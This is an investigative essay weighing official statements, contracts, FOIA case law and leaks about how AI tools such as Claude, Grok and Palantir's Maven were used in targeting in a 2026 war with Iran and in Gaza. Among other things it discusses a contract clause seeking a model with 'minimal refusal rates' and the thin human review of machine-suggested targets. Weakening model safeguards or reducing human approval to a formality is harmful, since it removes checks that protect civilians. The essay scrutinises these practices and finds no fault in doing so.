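Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, released a video about the campaign against Iran on 11 March 2026, its twelfth day. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* quotes him as saying that "advanced AI tools" helped his forces "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds". He said that AI could cut work that took hours or days to seconds, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He did not name any system. IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* reports that Cooper gave a similar account at a Pentagon briefing on 16 April, saying that teams used AI "every single day" and that humans were "always in the loop".

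"Sift" describes summarising intelligence. Cooper's statement would be true if a language model condensed the forty reports on the cold store into half a page. It would still be true if another tool then ranked the cold store first among 200 buildings and an officer approved the top 50 without reading further. Cooper also did not say what work used to take days, and it could be anything from translating intercepts to the whole of target development.

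Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, was slightly more specific at about the time the war began. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* reports that he listed synthesising documents and making logistics more efficient among the department's uses of Claude. Both uses are plausible and fairly harmless, but CBS News adds "among other tasks", which could include the target identification reported by the Wall Street Journal.

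In May, Cameron Stanley told a technology conference that the campaign had "leveraged" Palantir's Maven Smart System (MSS) to strike "13,000 targets in 38 days". Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) also cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said that the system could search libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action. Drafting courses of action is decision support, which goes further than Cooper's "sift". But the spokesperson was describing what the software can do, and the Pentagon declined to give examples of its use in Iran.

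In the remarks that Breaking Defense quotes, Stanley praised Palantir's software but did not mention Grok, which he credited heavily in the declaration he signed a few weeks later, in June. He may have left out the names of models for security or commercial reasons, so the omission proves little by itself. However, according to CSIS, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told reporters in March that the company's products were integrated with Anthropic's and would probably be integrated with other language models "in the future". This is further evidence that the language model in Maven early in the war was Claude.

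The officials' target counts also help to date the strikes in Stanley's declaration. On 11 March, Cooper gave a total of more than 5,500 targets, or roughly 460 a day. If the campaign reached 13,000 after 38 days, it averaged just under 300 a day after that date. Stanley's figure of 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or 500 a day, therefore fits the opening weeks better than the later ones, when Grok is more likely to have been available. This is only suggestive, because a late burst of strikes could have reached the same rate and the officials may have counted targets differently.

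Breaking Defense also obtained usage figures. Classified use of MSS rose by 89% during the campaign and unclassified use by 38%, while peak daily token use rose by 4,425%. At one point the system processed about 20 billion tokens a day, ten times the figure Stanley's declaration gave for the top-secret network alone. Text processing evidently grew much faster than other uses. People may have begun giving the models much longer documents, or running automated agents that process the same material repeatedly. These figures don't measure how often the summaries were wrong.

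### Maven on stage

Stanley gave a fuller account of targeting at a Palantir conference in March, where he showed MSS taking a target from detection to strike. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, an unofficial transcript with screenshots, shows the steps. An image-recognition model marks vehicles in drone video. The operator clicks on one and picks "Nominate to board", which Stanley summarised as "left click, right click, left click". The vehicle then appears as a card on a digital board, whose columns run from deliberate and dynamic targeting, through weapon pairing, to execution and damage assessment.

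On the next screen, the software recommends what should attack the vehicle. Users can adjust how much weight it gives to travel time, distance, fuel and munitions. In the demonstration it recommended STRYKER1, which carried a heavy machine gun and could reach the target in 4 minutes and 23 seconds. Stanley said "we automatically identify what the best asset to prosecute a target looks like". He also said "we select one", so a person still chooses among the options. Flecto describes that choice as a yes-or-no approval, but this is Flecto's own interpretation.

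This is decision support of the kind that Moore had found inadequate in 2024. By 2026 Stanley was presenting it as part of software that the Pentagon was deploying across the department. The recommendations may well have improved, since CSIS describes large gains in the system's performance after 2024. But no official in these statements cited a test result showing that the software now chooses weapons as well as people do.

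Some demonstrations show capabilities that are only planned. In 2023 Palantir showed an analyst asking an AI assistant about a battlefield and receiving courses of action, but CSIS notes that the scenario illustrated future capabilities. Presenters also choose examples that work. In Stanley's demonstration, the object identified as a vehicle was one, and his ten-minute talk left no time to show an operator opening forty reports and finding one about fish traders.

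Palantir's representatives have described more automation than Stanley did. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports for the defence publisher Janes on conversations with them in May 2026. She understood that parts of the platform can run automatically to the point where a person approves a target and the system then connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, soldiers did this from a phone or tablet. With such a system, software would come close to aiming the weapon, but a commander who used it could still truthfully say that a human made the final decision. The trials are not evidence that US forces fought this way in Iran.

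### Lavender and the Gospel

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have had to answer much more detailed allegations. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’* that the army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, with little human oversight. His account, published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six intelligence sources. One of them, quoted by Airwars, said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and felt he added only "a stamp of approval". A separate tool, Habsora (the Gospel), proposes buildings and other physical sites as targets.

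The Guardian published the IDF's reply as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF denied using AI to pick out militants, or using a system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of "confirmed military operatives eligible to attack".

Calling Lavender a database reveals very little about what it contained or how officers used it. A database can hold a score beside each name, and officers can treat a high score as almost decisive. A list of unconfirmed suspects would also fit the IDF's description. But the IDF's denial about prediction contradicts Abraham's account on any ordinary reading. If software estimated how likely each man was to be a militant, the denial could be true only if the IDF defined AI or prediction unusually narrowly.

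The IDF (2024) published a longer explanation in June 2024 and last updated it on 19 October 2026, so a sentence quoted from the current version may not date from 2024. In it, the IDF rejects the claim that the tools "autonomously select strike targets" but does not repeat its denial about prediction. It says that an analyst must examine each suggestion, that an authorised officer must approve the target, and that neither tool can be the "sole basis" for identifying one. All of this could be true even if the officer spent only 20 seconds checking a name. Much of the explanation describes what the rules require, which does not show whether officers follow them.

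The IDF has changed how it describes the Gospel. After a short war in Gaza in May 2021, officials boasted of their "first AI war", according to a Guardian report quoted by OODA Loop. Northeast Herald's *Lavender and Gospel* quotes an IDF statement that the system uses automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace" and gives the researcher a recommendation "with the help of artificial intelligence". In the longer explanation, the IDF writes that the Gospel "suggests" objects for an analyst to research and cannot generate targets on its own. These versions are compatible if the IDF now uses "target" only for something an officer has approved. But officials had reason to exaggerate the automation in 2021 and to play it down once it drew criticism.

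A Washington Post investigation republished by NZ Herald describes algorithms that produce coordinates for tunnels, rockets and other military targets. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank. If that is right, people approve the targets, but the software proposes particular places to attack, so it supports decisions as well as summarising intelligence. The IDF's stated goal of a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and the analyst's identification offers limited reassurance, because an analyst who agreed with every recommendation would meet it. *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the IDF did not explain what happens when the machine and the analyst disagree.

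Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, infers the role of AI from the scale of the bombing. By his account, the chief of staff told the cabinet about 48 hours into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets and that the army did not have 5,000 approved ones. On 10 November 2023, after 35 days, the army said it had attacked 15,000. Ben Daniel concludes that AI accounts for the increase, and that a human signature on each strike reveals very little when there are thousands of targets. His point about signatures is strong. His explanation for the increase is plausible, but the army could also have reached 15,000 by assigning more analysts or accepting weaker evidence, and the total does not show which explanation is right.

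In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew abbreviation for expected collateral damage. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) reports that the film relies on testimony from intelligence officers and soldiers. The day after the premiere, the IDF objected that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served. By 1 October it was dismissing them as junior intelligence personnel who misrepresented how strikes work, according to *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (i24NEWS, 2026). The IDF also denied letting AI select targets, according to *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026).

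The IDF had narrowed its objection further by 7 December, when the Guardian put the film online. i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026) reports the military's position that the interviews dealt mainly with early intelligence gathering and offered little insight into the approval of strikes. This is a reasonable objection to the witnesses' testimony about commanders and lawyers. It comes close to supporting their testimony about AI, because the IDF itself says that intelligence analysts use Lavender and the Gospel. The Guardian replied that some witnesses had taken part in final approval, and that it had checked their testimony against leaked classified documents and other sources.

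Abraham's earlier reporting also supports part of the IDF's case. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* notes that one of his sources said strikes were subject to a collateral damage examination after Lavender had identified a suspect. The two sides therefore largely agree that an approval process existed, but they disagree about how much civilian harm it allowed and how carefully it was applied.

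### What the familiar phrases leave out

The Israeli replies often deny a narrower claim than the one a reporter made. Abraham alleged that people checked Lavender's output too little, and the IDF denied that targets were selected without human involvement. His headline did call Lavender an "AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree", and a spokesperson may reasonably respond to that. Readers can put the allegation and the denial side by side to see what the denial leaves open. In this case, the denial could be true even if people hurriedly approved Lavender's suggestions.

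American and Israeli officials both say that humans make the final decision. That rules out strikes that no person approved, which reporters have not generally alleged in either war. It leaves open what the software had already filtered out and whether approval works as a real check. i24NEWS notes that the IDF has not said how often officers overrode the tools' recommendations. That figure would help, but if officers rejected only 2%, the recommendations might have been excellent or the officers might not have been reading them. Someone would have to re-examine a sample of the approved targets to find out.

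Officials also tend to publish figures for speed but not for error. Airwars cites the former head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency as saying that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. That rate is unremarkable if he meant labels on images, but would be hard to believe if he meant targets that officers had properly considered.

Faster targeting can produce more mistakes even when software lowers the error rate. Suppose a staff approves 100 targets a day and gets 3% of them wrong, or three a day. With new software, it approves 1,000 a day and gets 1.5% wrong, or 15 a day. A commander could truthfully say that AI had made targeting ten times faster and halved the error rate, even though the staff was now approving five times as many wrong targets each day.

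Stanley told the conference in May that people and machines together could "drastically reduce the errors", but Breaking Defense reports no error rate from him. He did not discuss the Iranian school that US forces had hit on the first day. The IDF also asserts that its tools reduce errors but gives no rate. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In a different context, The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports that the IDF acknowledges more mistakes can happen in operations such as the hostage rescue of June 2024, when people have less time to understand the battlefield.

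### Why officials stay vague

Some of the vagueness is justified. Cooper introduced his examples in the March video as "the ones that aren't classified", according to a transcript on Dailymotion. Airwars reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys make Maven's image recognition less reliable, and that its accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain. If Central Command published accuracy figures for each kind of landscape, Iranian missile crews would know where Maven was least likely to detect them.

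Keeping information from an enemy is a much weaker reason for withholding details about the people who review targets. An enemy could do little with the average time an officer spent on a target folder last year, or with the share of nominations that officers rejected. American officials may also have a legal motive for silence. If they confirm a fact publicly and specifically enough, courts can treat this as official acknowledgement, which stops the government from refusing to confirm the same fact later. Some officials ask for trust. During the dispute over limits on Claude, Michael told CBS News that "at some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing".

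Politics may also have been a reason Cooper did not name the "advanced AI tools" he described. He spoke two days after Anthropic had sued the Pentagon, when praising Claude by name would have been awkward even if security rules had allowed it.

A vague statement can still be useful if the speaker rules out something specific, as Moore did with the deployment of weapons, or admits a weakness, as she did with the recommendation engine. Cooper's video is valuable mainly for its date and speaker. By 11 March 2026, the commander of the campaign had acknowledged under his own name that his forces were using AI to process information for decisions in the war.

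## Contracts, released records and company statements

Contracts for military AI models should be more specific than public statements that use phrases like "advanced AI tools", because the people who draft a contract expect the other side to hold them to it. The contracts now public are fairly specific about who works with whom, but much less specific about what the models do with a target.

### The four contracts

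The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. The news site obtained them by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The documents cover deals worth up to $200 million each that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI made with the Pentagon in the summer of 2025, as well as later amendments.

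The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The planned applications ranged from "warfighting" and automated decisions to logistics and intelligence. In all four contracts, the Pentagon also hoped to refine the models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Enhancing military decisions could mean ranking targets for an officer or helping a supply clerk order tyres. None of the passages that The Intercept quotes mentions a target list or the Maven Smart System (MSS).

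Much of the paperwork covers an exchange of information. The companies could receive briefings on the military's "operational missions and threats" and datasets for testing their models on military tasks. In return, they would report on their models' performance, comment on the department's AI strategy, join tabletop exercises and forecast the risks of future models. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI.

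Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The published clauses clearly support her point about close collaboration, but the point about targeting is an inference, probably a fair one, from words like "warfighting". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the risk forecasts because companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products. An investigator who relied on those forecasts would learn only about the failures the supplier had looked for and chosen to report.

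The test datasets would reveal more than the contracts. If the Pentagon had asked the models to summarise informants' reports like those on the invented cold store, the test scores might show how often a model omits a detail such as the fish traders.

The government redacted descriptions of the work added in later amendments, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. In an OpenAI amendment of 27 February 2026, it blacked out an entire section headed "System Oversight". That section might set out who can audit the model and who keeps its logs, or it might only name the officials who approve invoices. The Intercept found no such section in the xAI and Google documents, but this is weak evidence that those companies' agreements lack one, because it is still waiting for their contracts for classified networks.

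The same amendment lets OpenAI place its engineers in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, which are the headquarters that run military operations. An OpenAI employee could therefore work in a building where staff plan strikes, but the clause doesn't show where any engineer has been placed.

### The clause on refusals

One of the released documents led to a dispute over whether it was a contract. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that amendment P00003 called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that rarely declines to do what a user asks.

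OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon had proposed this language, but the company had rejected it and the signed contract did not contain it. There is credible evidence against this account. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, none of the pages it received is marked as a draft, and on 6 February both parties signed a document that indicates agreement to P00003. A government lawyer first confirmed that the released text was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that confirmation.

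Two texts could have had the same number, and a clerk could have released the wrong one. The signed copy would settle this. But Evans's denial already establishes that the Pentagon asked for such a model, and the company had no obvious reason to invent the request.

A military customer has ordinary reasons to want fewer refusals. A commercial model might refuse to translate an intercepted call about missile launchers because the subject is weapons, leaving an analyst without the translation. Fewer refusals wouldn't make the translation more accurate, and they could remove a safeguard if the public version would have refused to rank a building 150 metres from a clinic.

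### Intended use and actual use

A contract shows what the parties planned when they signed it. The supplier may deliver late, the customer may dislike the prototype, or a unit may use it for something nobody had discussed. The OpenAI contract therefore can't show whether an analyst ever gave the company's model the forty reports on the cold store.

Procurement notices, the short announcements in which the Pentagon makes new contracts public, usually give the supplier, the maximum value and a sentence or two about the work. The maximum can be far more than the amount committed. The June 2025 notice for OpenAI's award put the value at $200 million, but the Pentagon committed just under $2 million at the outset. The notice described prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI's announcement gave examples such as health care for service members, acquisition data and cyber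 defence. Both descriptions can be accurate, but a reader who saw only the company's would not have guessed that the work involved warfighting.

Contracts can also leave out how a system is actually used. Claude reached the armed forces largely through Palantir, so the prototype contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon would reveal little about what officers did with Claude inside Palantir's software. An investigator would also need Palantir's agreements with Anthropic and with the Pentagon.

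Contracts help most with establishing dates. The Pentagon and OpenAI signed their amendment for classified networks one day before the strikes on Iran began, so OpenAI's models are very unlikely to have helped plan the opening attacks through that deal. The equivalent xAI document could narrow the period in which Grok might have entered MSS. A deployment approval, an acceptance test or an invoice would narrow it further, because staff normally produce those when a product arrives rather than when someone orders it.

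### An inventory without the Pentagon

Civilian agencies have to publish more. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), requires them to list their uses of AI every year. The form has fields for the vendor, the system's outputs and the date it went into operation. For systems already in use that the agency considers high-impact, it also covers testing before deployment, independent review, operator training and a fail-safe.

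An investigator would ask nearly the same questions about MSS. But the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to submit the inventory, and other agencies may leave out AI that is part of a national security system. Because of this exemption, the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, also left the Pentagon out of part of a review of generative AI.

The budget office also lets agencies report common uses of AI in bulk, including booking travel, sorting email and summarising the key points of a lengthy report. That is reasonable for most civilian offices. In the cold store example, however, a summary of lengthy reports keeps the person who estimates the harm from learning about the civilians.

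The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive (2026). Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) examined the more than 400 entries that name a vendor and found that 234 involved technology based on OpenAI's models, 33 involved Google's products, 26 involved Claude and three involved Grok. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* cautions that agencies report their own uses and that some offices are unsure what to include.

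These figures do little to undermine Cameron Stanley's sworn praise of Grok, because agencies had been able to buy Grok cheaply for only a few months when they compiled the lists, and none of the entries concerns the military. A Pentagon source's statement to Reuters that many staff preferred other companies' tools is slightly more relevant, but the source's examples came from the department's research agency, DARPA, where people write code and analyse engineering problems. Officers on a targeting staff may value different things, such as speed, which Emil Michael said Maven users liked in Grok.

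### Grok for Government and the Grok Gov Model

The Pentagon has at least two products with confusingly similar names. "Starshield AI's Grok for Government" is the version on GenAI.mil, the department's chat portal. The Department of War's launch announcement described it as accredited for sensitive but unclassified information. The examples of use in the announcement are market research by equipment buyers and supply chain management by logistics staff, though its promise of missions executed "faster and with greater precision" could easily be mistaken for a claim about bombing.

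Stanley's declaration uses the name "Grok Gov Model" for a model inside MSS. He signed it in June, about two months before the other product appeared on the portal, so he cannot have been describing the portal's version as already in use there. The two may share an underlying model, but neither the announcement nor the declaration establishes that. Under a separate arrangement, the GSA, the government's purchasing agency, offers civilian agencies Grok models for 42 cents per organisation.

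Evidence that Grok for Government makes mistakes on the portal does not establish how the model in MSS behaves. A records request made under the wrong name may return unrelated documents, such as files about spare parts.

The portal's history also shows that a product can arrive months after it is announced. Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January that Grok would join the Pentagon's network and promised leading models on every classified and unclassified network "very soon". Grok took about seven months to reach the unclassified portal. Classified systems are on a separate schedule, but the delay is another reason to doubt that Grok was working in MSS within days of xAI's agreement in February.

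### Refusals to confirm or deny

Records about MSS are much harder to obtain than contracts. Exemption 1 of FOIA lets an agency withhold properly classified information. If the requester sues, the agency usually defends its decision with an affidavit from one of its own officials. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, judges give such affidavits "substantial weight". Judges can rule for the agency without a trial if the affidavit is reasonably specific and nothing suggests bad faith. The requester has difficulty disputing the affidavit without having seen the document.

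An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA used to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. In *Wolf v. CIA* (D.C. Circuit, 2007), the CIA gave this answer to a researcher who requested its files on Jorge Eliécer Gaitán, a Colombian politician murdered in 1948.

A requester can overcome either refusal by showing official acknowledgement. The test comes from *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990), a case that, in the Department of Justice's summary, began with a historian's request for CIA records on an apparent kidnapping. It has three parts:

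1. The information sought must be as specific as the information already released.
2. It must match that information.
3. The earlier release must have been official and documented.

Judges apply the test strictly. Wolf showed that a CIA director had read dispatches about Gaitán aloud to Congress in 1948, but the court held that the agency had acknowledged having only those records. Disclosures by anyone other than the agency generally don't count. In *Frugone v. CIA* (1999), the D.C. Circuit let the CIA refuse to confirm that a man had worked for it, even though he had proof from the government's personnel office.

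*Moore v. CIA* (D.C. Circuit, 2011) is closer to the Grok case because it also depended on a court declaration. The FBI had released a partly blacked-out report, and an official swore in the declaration that the CIA had asked for certain deletions to protect its information. The trial judge ruled that the official had acknowledged, at most, the specific information in those deleted passages. The appeals court agreed that the declaration did not force the CIA to say whether it held other records.

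Even a president's statement can be too vague to confirm that a programme existed. In 2017, Donald Trump complained on Twitter about a newspaper's report on his ending "massive, dangerous, and wasteful payments" to Syrian rebels. In *The New York Times v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2020), the Second Circuit found that neither this nor his other remarks acknowledged that the CIA had run such a programme.

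Requesters sometimes win in court. In 2013, in a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union, the D.C. Circuit held that the CIA could no longer refuse to confirm or deny any interest in drone strikes, because senior officials, including the agency's own director, had discussed them in public. But the courts later let the CIA withhold the documents themselves.

### Applying the test to the Grok declaration

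Stanley's declaration easily meets the requirement of an official, documented release. He runs the Pentagon's AI office and signed the declaration under penalty of perjury, and the Justice Department posted it. The other two parts of the test are harder to meet, because he gave specific totals but was vague about almost everything else. The table below lists predicted rulings.

| Record | Could the Pentagon still refuse to confirm that it exists? | What it would probably have to release |
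|---|---|---|
| A document that places Grok in MSS | No | That fact |
| The source of the token count for the top-secret network | No | The daily total, without a breakdown by unit or model |
| The report behind the 2,000 targets | No | The totals, without dates or places |
| The approval that let MSS users start using Grok | Probably not | Nothing, because Stanley gave no date |
| The target list for the 96 hours | Probably not | Nothing |
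| Grok's prompts and outputs about those targets | Perhaps | Nothing |

The lower half of the table lists the records that would establish Grok's role. Common Dreams notes that Stanley did not identify any of the 2,000 targets, so nobody could match a target folder to what he disclosed. His declaration also does not bind the CIA, which could still refuse to say whether it uses Grok.

A records request could be useful even if it failed. The Justice Department's lawyers wrote that Grok "enabled" the strikes, while AFP's version of Stanley's sentence says that Maven did. If the Pentagon refused to confirm that it had records showing how Grok enabled the strikes, it would no longer be standing by its own lawyers' account. If it replied that Stanley had meant Maven, it would be publicly correcting the court filing. Officials might well avoid both answers by acknowledging that records exist and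 withholding all of them.

The test only limits what an agency can be forced to release. Officials may choose to disclose more, but they don't appear eager to. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an advocacy group, accuses the Pentagon of trying to put many unclassified records beyond the reach of FOIA too. xAI's contract for classified networks is probably the record most likely to be released, because the government has already released OpenAI's in redacted form.

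### What the companies have said

Suppliers can publish statements without going through a records office, but they usually do so to sell something or defend themselves. In July 2025, xAI (2025) introduced its government products, including custom models for national security, and promised models "soon available in classified and other restricted environments". The announcement described what customers could buy and did not mention targeting. xAI's deal for classified systems came seven months later.

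Anthropic disclosed more in February 2026, when Amodei listed operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's existing uses, as well as intelligence analysis and simulation. He also promised that if the Pentagon dropped Claude, the company would help avoid disrupting "ongoing military planning, operations, or other critical missions". Operational planning is probably decision support, and his promise implies that people were relying on Claude for such planning at the time.

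He had reason to stress Claude's usefulness, because Anthropic was about to lose a customer, but also reason to play down its military role, because Anthropic sells to people who dislike the idea of Claude being used in war planning. His list is therefore decent evidence that the military used Claude in planning. Like the contracts, it doesn't name a target, and it ends with "and more", which leaves other uses unspecified.

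In OpenAI's most specific statement, Evans told The Intercept that under the signed agreement the Pentagon may not use the company's models to spy on Americans en masse, to control autonomous weapons or to make "high-stakes automated decisions". If an OpenAI model ranked the cold store above 199 other buildings and an officer approved it, the company could say that a person had made the decision. The limits restrict aiming without a person, but they still allow the models to be used in most of the targeting cycle.

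Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reports that one of the companies said its agreement requires human oversight "in certain situations". Without the contract, outsiders cannot tell whether those situations include approving a strike.

### What a supplier can see

When people use a commercial model over the internet, its supplier can usually log their questions, look for abuse and close accounts. On a classified network, the customer runs the model and keeps the logs. Anthropic gave evidence in court that it could not read the military's prompts to Claude, and the Pentagon stopped disputing this. A supplier may therefore never learn that somebody has broken a limit in its contract, which makes the limit hard to enforce.

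Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "to our knowledge" the company's two limits had not slowed the military's use of Claude. Bloomberg News later asked him whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in the strike on the Iranian school, and The Intercept reports that he did not know. That answer is convenient for the company, but both it and the earlier hedge are what one would expect from a supplier that cannot see how the military uses its product. His answer is not evidence for or against Claude's involvement.

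Even unclassified products can be partly closed off. Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT Mil keeps users' data within its own environment and that the data will not be used for training. That does not establish whether any OpenAI employee can look at a conversation after a complaint.

Few employees of an AI company can see how a military uses its model. The main exception is engineers who work inside a command, who might see the prompts, the ranked list of targets and the officer who approved the top 50 without reading further. They would also hold security clearances, so they could not lawfully describe any of this to the public, or even to most of their colleagues. The company's spokesperson could therefore truthfully deny knowing what the model did, even if one of its engineers knew.

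OpenAI relies partly on the model itself to enforce the company's limits, since Evans said that its tools refuse uses that cross them. The disputed clause matters more than it might seem because refusals work without anyone watching, and they may be the only part of a supplier's policy that still operates on a network the supplier cannot monitor.

Microsoft's statements about Israel show how much a supplier can miss about the use of its own products. In May 2025, after protests by its employees, the company said it had reviewed its work for Israel's defence ministry and had found no evidence to date that anyone had used its Azure cloud service or AI products to target or harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged in the same statement that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

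In August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had stored a huge collection of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Some of their sources said officers had used the recordings to research air strike targets. Microsoft ordered a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff the company had found evidence for parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some services that a unit in the ministry had been using.

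The September statement deserves more weight than the May one because Microsoft was admitting something embarrassing and giving up some business, though it also had angry employees to satisfy. However, Microsoft examined its own business records and did not open the customer's files, so it could confirm that the ministry had used storage and AI services, but not whether a recording had ever led to a strike. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had drawn on people outside Microsoft who knew things the company could not find out.

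## Investigations of individual strikes

Military investigators examining a single strike can open the target folder, question the officer who approved the target and find out which software the staff used, whereas Microsoft could search only its own business records. The investigators could therefore establish whether AI contributed to that strike, which a statement about a whole campaign cannot do.

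The strike on a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, has raised this question most urgently. At least one missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school during lessons on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war. Early Iranian reports put the dead at 175 or more. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156, including 120 pupils. Of those pupils, 73 were boys, although most accounts describe a girls' school.

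UN investigators counted at least 178 deaths from Minab and a second strike combined. The second strike killed 22, which also leaves 156 for Minab. This count may not be independent of the prosecutor's, since the UN team could have used the prosecutor's list. In a July reconstruction carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Associated Press still had no complete list of the dead and could not establish how many munitions had hit the school.

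### The official statements

On 5 March Reuters reported that an initial internal inquiry had found US forces probably responsible. Two days later President Trump told reporters that the strike was "done by Iran". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, standing next to him, said only that the matter was under investigation, according to ProPublica. The Daily Herald reported that the White House gave much the same answer after the New York Times reported on 11 March that the preliminary inquiry blamed the US.

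Hegseth then announced a formal command investigation. WFMD reports that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, chose a general from outside the command to lead the investigation. Choosing an outsider was a sensible precaution, but the general still reported to the command whose strike he was examining.

His findings reached Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. An official told CNN that the command then needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Crust News, citing the same CNN report, quotes another official as saying that there was "no detailed analysis conducted" and that Central Command had "blocked anyone from looking into it". Both officials were anonymous, and each had an interest in defending their own side.

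In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the investigation was "complex" because the school stood on an active Iranian cruise missile base. He promised to publish the findings. Trump did not acknowledge much in June, when he made two incompatible remarks. He said "Mistakes are made. War is nasty", which sounds like an admission, but he also said "I don't think it was us", a remark that *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) dates to 24 June.

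The public knows about the investigation's findings only through leaks. The Pentagon was still calling the investigation "ongoing" in July. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported on 15 October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections, although it had been nearly finished for months.

### Reconstructions from outside

Independent researchers established fairly quickly that the US had fired. A video from an Iranian news agency shows a missile diving towards a clinic beside a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, the force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Two weapons specialists told TIME (2026) that it was a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. Tuquero and Ramirez Uribe (2026), in *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls’ school*, note that the US was the only country in the war that had Tomahawks. New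 Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* describes an open-source check that had already contradicted an early theory that Iran had bombed its own school.

The video shows a missile hitting the area next to the school, but not a strike on the school itself. Iran's state broadcaster published photographs of missile fragments that it said came from the school, but it had an obvious interest in the matter, and fragments can end up far from the impact site before someone photographs them. Satellite images supply some of the missing evidence. The New York Times (2026) found that a precision strike had severely damaged the school at about the time of the attacks on the neighbouring base.

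Satellite images also cast doubt on Cooper's description. An Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times found that the school was once inside the compound but that a wall separated the two by 2016. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes an image from 1 December 2025, three months before the war, showing people in front of the walled-off building and fresh paint on the grounds. The school also had its own website.

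In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that neither a stray missile nor damage from the strikes next door explained the destruction. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the US had committed a war crime. According to the mission, quoted in *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the US acted with "the requisite mental element of recklessness" because it had not checked what the building was. The State Department gave the findings no credibility and objected to the UN Human Rights Council, which had set up the mission. Its quoted reply did not dispute the analysis of the damage.

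If the mission is right about the point of impact, the missile went where planners sent it. That makes an aiming fault unlikely and places the mistake earlier, when somebody decided that the building was a military target. AI could have contributed to that decision by summarising intelligence or providing decision support. Outside researchers cannot establish whether it did, because the crater would look the same whether a language model, an analyst or a clerk in 2012 supplied the coordinates.

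### An old entry in a database

Nearly every leak from the American side concerns old data. According to the Times's account of the preliminary inquiry, Central Command relied on coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose database still showed the school building as belonging to the compound. The Washington Post's sources, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, were less consistent. One said that staff had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area but could not say whether the missile had missed the depot or staff had confused it with the school.

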